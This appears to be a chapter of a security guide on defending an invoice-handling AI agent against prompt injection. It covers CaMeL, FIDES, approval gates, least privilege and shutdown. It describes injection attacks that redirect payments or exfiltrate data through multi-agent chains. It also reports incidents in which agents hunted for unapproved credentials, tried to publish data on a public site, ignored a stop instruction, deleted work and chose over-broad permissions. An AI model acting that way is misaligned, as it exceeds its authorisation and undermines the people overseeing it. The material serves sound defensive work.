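CaMeL is a code-then-execute system that adds labels and policy checks to the two-model arrangement. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how CaMeL works, and the same steps can be applied to the invoice agent.

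**A trusted request becomes a program.** The company's standing request is to match each invoice to its order, draft the payment and acknowledge the invoice if the two agree, and otherwise pass the email to a clerk. The privileged model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this in simplified form:

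```
email = read_next_email()
found = ask_reader("Find the order number and total", email)
order = look_up_order(found.order_number)
if found.total == order.total:
    draft_payment(order.supplier, order.total)
    acknowledge_invoice(order.supplier)
else:
    send_to_clerk(email)
```

**A separate model reads the email.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the second line, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return an order number and a total. If the email contains an instruction to pay a different account, the quarantined model may try to obey it. But the model has no tools and the program has no place for an account number, so the most the model can do is return the wrong order number or total.

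The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value calculated from others inherits their labels. The total is therefore labelled as coming from an email. Under cautious labelling, the order record also gets this label, even though the company wrote it, because the email determined which order the program looked up.

**A policy checks each tool call.** Before making a call, the interpreter runs a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids sending money when the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. An equally strict rule for drafts would stop the invoice agent from working, because every draft begins with an email. The company instead needs a rule that allows a draft if the supplier, account and amount all match its own records.

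The email can still partly influence what happens next, because a mismatched total sends it to a clerk. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can only select among branches the program already contains. An email therefore cannot make this program write to fifty suppliers.

That protection depends on the original request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests in which a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that looped through the file and contained an instruction for each tool, so the file's author could choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. A standing request to "do whatever the supplier asks" could likewise let the supplier choose the invoice agent's actions.

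Since the invoice agent's request is the same every day, the company could have the model write the program once and an engineer review it. The result would be close to plain automation, with a language model used only for reading. The agent could no longer improvise when a supplier left out an order number, so the program would need a branch for that case.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT adds an earlier check. It translates the program into a set of states and uses a model checker to search every path for a violation. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

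This makes it possible to check some rules that a run-time monitor cannot enforce, such as "every supplier eventually gets a reply". CaMeLoT can reject a program if any path through it ends without a reply. The check applies only to the plan, so a mail server could still fail to deliver the message.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that responds to security alerts. One rule required human approval before the agent disconnected a computer from the network. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that broke a rule, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL could not easily express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT has an extra ability but is not a fair comparison of the two. CaMeLoT also cannot replace the run-time checks. It fully reproduced 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks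 and attacks, and most of the other six depend on facts that are available only when the program runs.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no additional policies. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinating agent put the summary, which included that instruction, into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

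The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for systems with several agents:

| Protection | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The three-agent example had already disproved the guarantee, so a score of 0.2% is less reassuring than it looks. If the company gave supplier replies to a separate agent, the approver would need to know whether text from emails could reach that agent as part of its instructions.

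### CaMeL's test results and running costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo tests while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests by other groups support the security claim, but their results on task performance are less favourable.

CaMeL relies heavily on its policy checks to block attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that when the checks were turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL running on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

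*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while four succeeded against SecureClaw. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and SecureClaw completed 59. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97. The gap between 29 and 49 suggests that the result depends heavily on the model and on how testers connect CaMeL to the benchmark.

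An agent can resist an attack just by stopping early. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL stayed secure but failed to finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them (84%), CaMeL made at most two tool calls before ending with a message, which often just repeated what it had retrieved. These runs used MiniMax-M2.7, a model that did not always produce the programs CaMeL needs.

CaMeL also uses more computing. For the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as with no defence. For an office with several hundred invoices a month, the extra cost is probably small compared with one wrong payment. It can grow quickly in other kinds of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 tasks involving a computer screen, with up to five attempts each, cost $5.40 under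 CaMeL and $76.07 under FIDES, a related system from Microsoft.

### FIDES and labelled information

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels, so a result based on trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

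Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the confidentiality label with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the people who may read its reply are those who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, it could.

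FIDES checks tool calls against two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to act, and any inputs that matter, come from trusted data. It may send information out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

FIDES gives the planning model more freedom than CaMeL does. It hides untrusted text in variables, but the model can choose to read one. Everything the model then produces counts as untrusted, which limits what it can do afterwards. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a restricted question, such as whether an email contains an invoice. A yes-or-no answer carries too little information to hold an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

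These labels would help keep one bracket supplier's prices secret from the other. If the model had read Brandt's prices, FIDES would block its reply to Adler even if the reply mentioned no price. But Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data does not flow directly to the wrong reader. Adler might still learn something from which actions the agent took, or from not receiving a reply.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. These figures exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That gives a clear test of the policies, but a company doesn't know in advance where an attacker will place text, so it may label some sources wrongly.

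Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft and GitHub have also added labels to GitHub's connector for agents, and an experimental option in the coding agent Copilot CLI enforces policies for some of that connector's tools. These releases show that labelling can fit into ordinary agent software, but they came with no measurements from live use.

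If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, Microsoft's Agent Framework treats them as trusted and public. The rule for the banking agent had the same weakness, since it treated a missing risk tier as "standard". Before approving the invoice agent, someone should confirm that the mailbox reader labels every email and attachment as untrusted. Free-text notes in supplier records should carry the same label, because staff may have copied them from emails.

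### The Rule of Two

An approver can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) in a few minutes, without examining labels or programs. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties, because a typical attack needs A to get in, B to reach something valuable and C to do harm. If the agent needs all three, it should not act without human approval or another reliable check.

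The invoice agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, can look up prices and orders, and can create drafts and send replies. A person releases every payment, but the agent sends acknowledgements without approval, so under the rule it should not run unsupervised.

The company could control property C by having a clerk approve every reply and draft. Meta also accepts an agent that writes only to trusted recipients, but a supplier's address on file may not qualify, since the supplier could be the one seeking a competitor's prices. The company could also split the work between two sessions. The first would read the email without access to company data and return only an order number and a total. A new session would then look up the order and draft the payment without seeing the email. This split follows the dual LLM pattern, and it works only if nothing but those two values passes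 between the sessions.

The rule is a good way to identify agents that need closer examination, but satisfying it is weak evidence of safety. Meta points out that the rule does not address the agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design can satisfy it and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### What an attacker can still influence

Under most of these patterns, an attacker who cannot choose the action may still affect its contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied their patterns to ten example agents and assessed the security of most of the resulting designs. In the blog post *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, Hirschberg (2026) counts eight in which the researchers concede that some attacks still get through. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells software for monitoring agents. The researchers'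 paper gives no total, but readers can check its assessments of the strictest designs one by one.

| Example agent | What the researchers say remains |
|---|---|
| File assistant | A hostile file may end up in the wrong place |
| Database agent | Someone may extract data through the analysis |
| Email and calendar assistant | An attacker may alter the text of a reply |
| Customer service chatbot | An attacker may trigger the wrong request, but all the listed requests are presumably safe |
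| Booking assistant | They do not assess the designs that use the patterns |
| Product recommender | A review may boost its own product |
| CV screening assistant | A CV may raise its own ranking |
| Medicine leaflet chatbot | A user may get it to leave out a warning |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | Nothing in the summary of symptoms |
| Software engineering agent | An attack is unlikely to survive the strict formatting |

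Six of the ten clearly have a remaining weakness. Hirschberg counts eight by including the customer service chatbot, whose remaining actions the researchers presume safe, and the booking assistant, for which he relies on an earlier design that uses none of the six patterns. These weaknesses also differ in importance. An applicant can get a higher ranking with a dishonest CV, as they could with an impressive one, but a missing warning about a medicine could injure someone.

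Hirschberg is right that the patterns restrict which tool an agent uses more tightly than how the agent uses it. But he goes too far in claiming that none of the six restricts the values in a tool call. Map-reduce can limit a model's answer to yes or no, and CaMeL's policies can reject a payment because of where its amount came from.

In the invoice agent's program above, the payee and the amount come from the company's records, so a hostile email cannot redirect the money or increase the sum. But the email can still quote the number of a genuine order that the supplier has not yet delivered, and the agent will then draft a payment to the right supplier too early.

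Suppose a developer changes the program to take the bank account from the invoice, because suppliers sometimes change banks. The program makes the same tool calls in the same order, so the pattern's guarantee still holds, but a fraudster can now receive the money. Only a policy on the account number would stop this. A smaller change, such as accepting any total within 2% of the order, could let a dishonest supplier add €83.60 to the €4,180 invoice and overcharge in the same way on later ones.

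AgentDojo includes tasks in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a document. If an attacker has changed the document, the agent can pay the wrong account while appearing to follow the user's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, left this case or a similar one unresolved, and suggests that it is a limit of defences based on tracking information. Labels can show that an account number came from a document but not whether the number is right, so the company has to compare it with a record that the sender cannot change.

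### Lost usefulness and fewer approvals

The main objection to these designs is that they prevent agents from doing useful work. Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed in the absence of attacks, with and without policy checks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
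| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the tasks lost to the checks in three of the four settings, but completes far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent in all of them. Many of the banking failures were by design. The user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy blocked payments once the agent had read it. Invoice handling is similar work, so if a company installed FIDES with its standard policies, the agent might be able to do very little.

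Better models reduce the loss of usefulness these designs cause. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with o1, a reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Multi-CaMeL also made agents less useful, but that the loss generally shrank as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison between a protected agent that gets no human help and an unprotected one that can do anything is unfair, because organisations often require a person to approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, therefore counted the approvals each agent would need if a person had to approve only the actions that its security policy could not clear. They also built Prudentia,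 a successor to FIDES that tells the planning model about the policies so it can plan around them.

With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, they found:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, with approval of every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
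| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

The approval counts are averages over five runs. The protected agents are more useful by this measure because they interrupt people less often. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Part of this saving comes from letting the user mark text as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can trust the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The whole decision then rests on the user, who may not notice an instruction hidden in white text. This would be a poor choice for supplier invoices, since anyone can send one.

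The reply also doesn't fully answer the objection, because these designs suit narrow jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this when they recommend building agents for specific applications. An assistant that must handle whatever arrives in a manager's inbox can't plan its actions without reading the messages. The invoice agent has a narrow job, so these designs limit its usefulness less.

Kolluri and colleagues also limit their claim to approvals that guard against attacks. An agent may misread a legitimate invoice, and a label showing where a number came from will not reveal the mistake. The company could drop the approvals that exist only to catch injected instructions, but a clerk would still have to check each payment before releasing it.

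## Permissions, isolation, human approval and shutdown

The clerk who checks each payment is one of several controls outside the model. Others limit what the agent can reach, how much it can do before anyone notices, and how long it takes to stop it. These other controls matter most when the agent makes a mistake and the clerk misses it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers most of these controls. The Australian Signals Directorate published it on 1 May 2026 with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

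| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs, or someone steals its identity | The agent's login can also release payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure from the start | The agent keeps a permission after the finance controller withdraws it |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | The agent matches invoices to the wrong orders to clear its queue |
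| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A second agent schedules deliveries from a wrong match |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents share a login, and one of them drafted a bad payment |

Several of these risks combine in the agencies' procurement scenario, where an attacker took over an agent with broad access to contracts and payments. Other agents trusted the procurement agent's output without checking it. The attacker had no right to approve payments, but the agent did, and it used that right on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. With narrower rights, the agent could have done less for the attacker, and a cap on payments would have limited the loss.

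### Identity and least privilege

An agent should have its own account, with its own keys, and only the rights its job requires. A separate account lets the company trace an action to one agent and block that agent without locking out anyone else. Restricting the account's rights, which security engineers call least privilege, limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and having systems refuse any agent or key that isn't on it.

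To check this control, the approver gets a list from each connected system of every right the agent's account holds, including rights inherited from groups, and compares it with the authority record. Someone then logs in as the agent and attempts several prohibited actions.

Least privilege often fails because broad access is convenient. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data. It chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. A busy administrator could make the same choice when setting up the invoice agent. Some teams also run an agent under an employee's login, which gives the agent all of that employee's permissions and makes it hard to tell from the log which of them acted.

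### Authorisation at every call

Permissions saved at start-up, like those of the agencies' support agent, can go out of date while the agent is working.

Suppose the invoice agent starts at 8:00 with permission to draft payments to every supplier. At 11:00 the finance controller suspects that a criminal has taken over one supplier's mailbox, and suspends payments to that supplier. If the system checks permissions on every call, it refuses the next draft. If it checked them only at 8:00, the agent keeps drafting payments to that supplier until someone restarts it. A start-up check also cannot examine the supplier, amount or requester, because these are not yet known.

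An approver can test this by withdrawing a permission while the agent is halfway through a batch of test invoices. The next call that needs the permission should fail. The approver can also check what happens when the service that decides whether to allow calls goes down, because if calls then go through unchecked, any outage removes the control.

Even a check on every call can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and may send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction injected into a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The call passes because both the tool and the recipient are permitted, even though the file contains the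 data the user said not to send.

Catching this requires a record of where each file's contents came from, much like the labels in FIDES. The researchers built a monitor that keeps such a record, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions by one agent, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Short-lived credentials

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. A central service gives the agent a key for one job, and the key expires when the job ends or after a few minutes. The approver can test this by copying a key from a test run and trying it after it should have expired. Someone should also search the agent's files and settings for permanent keys.

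Agents sometimes find such keys by themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent's login failed partway through a task. The agent began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for help. Any permanent key stored there could have given it access that nobody had approved.

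Key expiry offers little protection against an attacker who still controls the agent, because the agent can keep requesting new keys. It also doesn't help if the attacker can finish the theft before the current key expires.

### Authority in chains of agents

When one agent passes work to another, the company has to decide whose rights apply. The World Economic Forum gives a simple rule, that the second agent should act only with the rights it shares with its caller:

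rights for this request = caller's rights ∩ called agent's rights

Suppose the invoice agent can read orders, draft payments and write to suppliers. It asks a correspondence agent, which can read customer accounts and write to both suppliers and customers, to send a message. They share only the right to write to suppliers, so that is all the correspondence agent can do for this request. In a longer chain, the request carries only the rights that every agent holds.

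The same rule can apply when the caller is a person. In the agencies' scenario about the agent that deleted firewall logs, the person who asked had no authority over those logs. If the system had required both the person and the agent to have permission, the deletion would have failed.

The rule works only if the system receiving the final request can identify who started it. If the correspondence agent contacts the mail server under its own name alone, the server applies that agent's full rights. Each request must therefore include the identity of everyone in the chain, in a form the agents cannot alter. A tester can have the invoice agent ask the correspondence agent to write to a customer, and confirm that the mail server rejects the request.

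A strict version of the rule may block legitimate work, since a company sometimes wants an agent to obtain one result it has no right to produce itself. A narrow tool with fixed rules is safer for this than a second agent with broad rights. For example, the invoice agent could use a tool that returns only whether a bank account matches the one on file, so that the agent cannot read the account number on file.

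Agents can also cause harm together while each stays within its rights. If one agent can add suppliers and another can draft payments, false information could pass from the first to the second and lead to a payment to a fake supplier. The company should consider those two permissions together, as it would before giving both to one employee.

Software that checks whether a request matches what the user wanted can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Anthropic explains that the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it appears authorised. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore runs one automated check when work is handed over and another when the results come back.

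### Isolation and outgoing traffic

Isolation keeps a compromised agent away from the company's other systems. The agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with separate memory and files, and a firewall allows connections only to listed addresses. The invoice agent needs only the model provider, the mail server and the finance system, so the firewall can block everything else. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that its agent service runs on small virtual machines and that its engineers have formally verified key parts of the software that creates them.

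The approver tests isolation by trying to connect from inside the agent's environment to an unlisted website, then to a neighbouring system such as payroll. Both attempts should fail. Tools that run on a vendor's servers need a separate check because the company's firewall doesn't control their traffic.

An agent can still send data out through an address that the firewall allows. When an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent at Anthropic tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check denied it. Programmers routinely use such sites, so a firewall for a coding agent might well have allowed the connection. The invoice agent could send data out through the mail server, where only the rule about recipients limits what leaves.

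Strict isolation takes work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Staff under pressure may gradually open the firewall, so the firewall's current settings are better evidence of isolation than the original design.

### Caps on spending and rate

Caps limit the harm an agent can do before anyone notices. A counter outside the model adds up the agent's drafts, emails or spending and refuses further calls at the limit. The largest possible loss is roughly:

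maximum loss = cap per day × days until someone notices

If the agent can draft payments worth up to €50,000 a day, and the company reconciles its accounts every five working days, up to €250,000 could be wrongly paid out before the next reconciliation. Reaching that total would require a clerk to approve every bad draft, but halving the daily cap would halve the maximum regardless of how well the clerk checks.

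At 500 invoices a month, the agent handles about 24 each working day. A daily cap of 40 drafts allows for busy days and would stop an agent that began drafting hundreds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a failure in which connected agents keep revising their plans and passing unclear tasks to each other until they exhaust the system's resources. The same kind of limit helps with this failure.

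A tester should submit the 41st draft, then restart the agent and try again, because some counters reset on restart. An agent can easily avoid a limit on each payment by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Caps may also interrupt legitimate work at the end of the month. If staff respond by permanently raising the cap, it gradually stops protecting anything.

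### Human approval and its error rate

Human approval is meant to ensure that no consequential action happens on the model's judgement alone. The system pauses, shows a person the proposed action, and carries it out only if that person agrees. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

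Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, and an earlier figure was 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Experiments in which the researchers know which requests are bad provide better evidence.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and 86.4% of the testers approved it. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers a series of office requests, half of them unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

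The last column below applies each result to an invoice agent that makes ten wrong drafts a month.

| Experiment | Share of bad requests that people approved | Wrong drafts that would get through, out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 24.2% | 2.4 |
| Yan, approving every action | 40.3% | 4.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 5.5 |
| Anthropic, one dangerous command per session | 86.4% | 8.6 |

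None of these experiments tested accounts clerks, so the figures only illustrate the range. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces human approval, and its testers were working on code that wasn't theirs. In Yan's study, some approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who reviewed each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

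Bad requests were also far more common in two of these experiments than in an office, where perhaps one draft in 50 is wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, so a clerk could do worse than Hossain's volunteers.

People miss dangerous commands partly because of fatigue. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Trust is another reason. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to compromised agents, argues that someone who delegates a task shifts from asking whether it is safe to asking whether it is done.

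Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that inadequate user review played a part in 105. In 80, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it.

**Showing more.** Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups a different approval screen:

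| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

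Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the combined effect may have helped further. The estimated gain over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. For violations that depended on connecting several steps, people did equally badly with the two fullest screens, approving 7 of 30 with each.

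The extra time is acceptable for the invoice agent. At 500 drafts a month, switching from the shortest screen to the last one would add a little over two hours to the clerks' monthly work. Their screen should show the bank account on file as well as the original invoice, the order and any earlier payments.

A company could reduce the number of approval requests by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this by letting one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions than the people who were asked about every action. Rules save attention only if they decide in advance whether an action is allowed, so the company should enforce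 the "prohibited" column of the authority record without offering anyone a choice.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is tired and may approve a malicious one, so more oversight can produce a worse result. This finding comes from modelling, not from observing people, but it is consistent with the decline among Anthropic's testers. An attacker could also cause this fatigue deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

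Approving a plan before the agent starts takes one decision instead of many. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people read plans more carefully, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan because they want something different. Approving plans would help little with the invoice agent, whose plan is nearly the same every day. Ordinary code could instead check that the order, delivery and bank account match, and put the drafts that fail at the top of the clerk's list. The clerk would still approve every payment, but would spend most of the time on the doubtful ones.

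Claude Code's automated check, which uses a language model, blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, including 800 that people approved. People stopped only six that the check allowed, so human approval added almost nothing to it in that setting. The check is not reliable enough to be a guarantee either. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

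**Checking the clerks' review.** If approval has become a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and examining a sample of their decisions. The company can also plant wrong proposals, with software ready to block them before they take effect. For example, each month it could add a few drafts with the wrong amount and count how many the clerks catch. The World Economic Forum suggests rotating the approvers.

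### Logs the agent cannot change

A log lets the company work out what happened and find the other cases affected by the same fault. The gateway should write the log to storage where the agent's account has no permission to edit or delete it. AWS compares this with the rule that employees cannot edit their own audit records.

The approver should try to delete a log entry using the agent's credential, then choose a payment at random and ask someone outside the project to reconstruct it from the log alone. That person should be able to identify the email, the order, each tool call, the versions of the model and instructions, and the clerk who approved the draft.

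A protected log can still be misleading, as were the normal-looking entries in the procurement scenario. Some tools take actions that the log doesn't cover, and the record of what a chain of agents did may be split across several logs. Long logs are also hard to read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest comparing the agent's own reports with system records.

### Rollback

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Rolling back the agent means restoring an earlier version of its model, instructions and tools, which is possible only while the supplier still offers that model. Rolling back the company's data means reversing the changes the agent made.

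Restoring last night's copy of the finance system would remove the agent's bad drafts, but also everything the staff entered today. Reversing only the agent's changes requires a record of what each value was before the agent changed it. The company should rehearse this reversal on a test copy of the system by letting the agent make 50 wrong drafts among a day's ordinary work, removing them, and checking that the rest of the work is still there. The agent also has to be denied access to the backup, because if it deleted both the data and the backup, the company could not recover the data.

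A company can't take back an email that a supplier has read, but if replies wait 30 minutes before they are sent, someone who notices a fault can still cancel them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that people deciding whether to permit an action care whether they can undo it, so the approval screen should show the clerk whether the action can be undone.

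### Stopping the agent

Typing "stop" into the agent's chat only gives the model another instruction, which it may ignore. A dependable stop works outside the model, by withdrawing the agent's credentials, ending its process and cancelling any queued work. Withdrawing the credentials first also blocks any copies or secondary agents that use them. Withdrawal works only if systems check authorisation at every call, since a saved permission would let the agent continue.

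Software can also stop an agent automatically. When Claude Code's automated check denies three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts a person to take over. If nobody is available, it ends the process. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

The best way to test shutdown is a drill in which someone from accounts payable stops the agent in the middle of a test batch, without help from the developers. The approver measures the time from the stop to the agent's last effect on any system and looks for anything still running or pending, such as delayed replies or drafts that the overnight job could pay. The drill should also take place once while the agent's usual owner is away.

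Staff may hesitate to stop an agent if they have no other way to pay suppliers, so the company needs a manual procedure and people who remember how to use it. Someone also has to deal with the agent's unfinished work. If the agent drafted a payment but didn't record it before it was stopped, a clerk could enter the invoice again and pay it twice.

### Three incidents

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions existed only as text for the model. The setup lacked an approval step enforced by the mail system and a way to cut off the agent's access. Yan's brief account doesn't explain why the model didn't follow the instructions.

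Anthropic describes an incident from its internal log in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a shared code store). In a similar example adapted from that log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Either a credential that couldn't delete shared branches or a required approval for each deletion would have prevented the harm. Anthropic attributes the incident to the model taking more initiative than the user intended, but doesn't say when it happened or how much work was lost.

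On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers spent months getting into employees' computers, and on 20 October they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

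The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said that only the AI tool was new. He said the other steps were familiar and included the misuse of an over-broad permission to deploy software. If Segal is right, least privilege was one missing control. A cap on transfers might also have reduced the loss, because the money left quickly, but neither article describes what limits Binance had. They also don't explain how the attackers used the AI tool or what it could access, so the case is weak evidence about agents in particular. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of what the thieves took.

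## Writing approval gates that can be tested

An approver can test most of these controls, for instance by trying an expired key or stopping the agent in the middle of a batch. An approval gate is a set of criteria that an agent must meet, with evidence, before it moves to the next stage of use. It combines such tests with the results of the evaluation suite.

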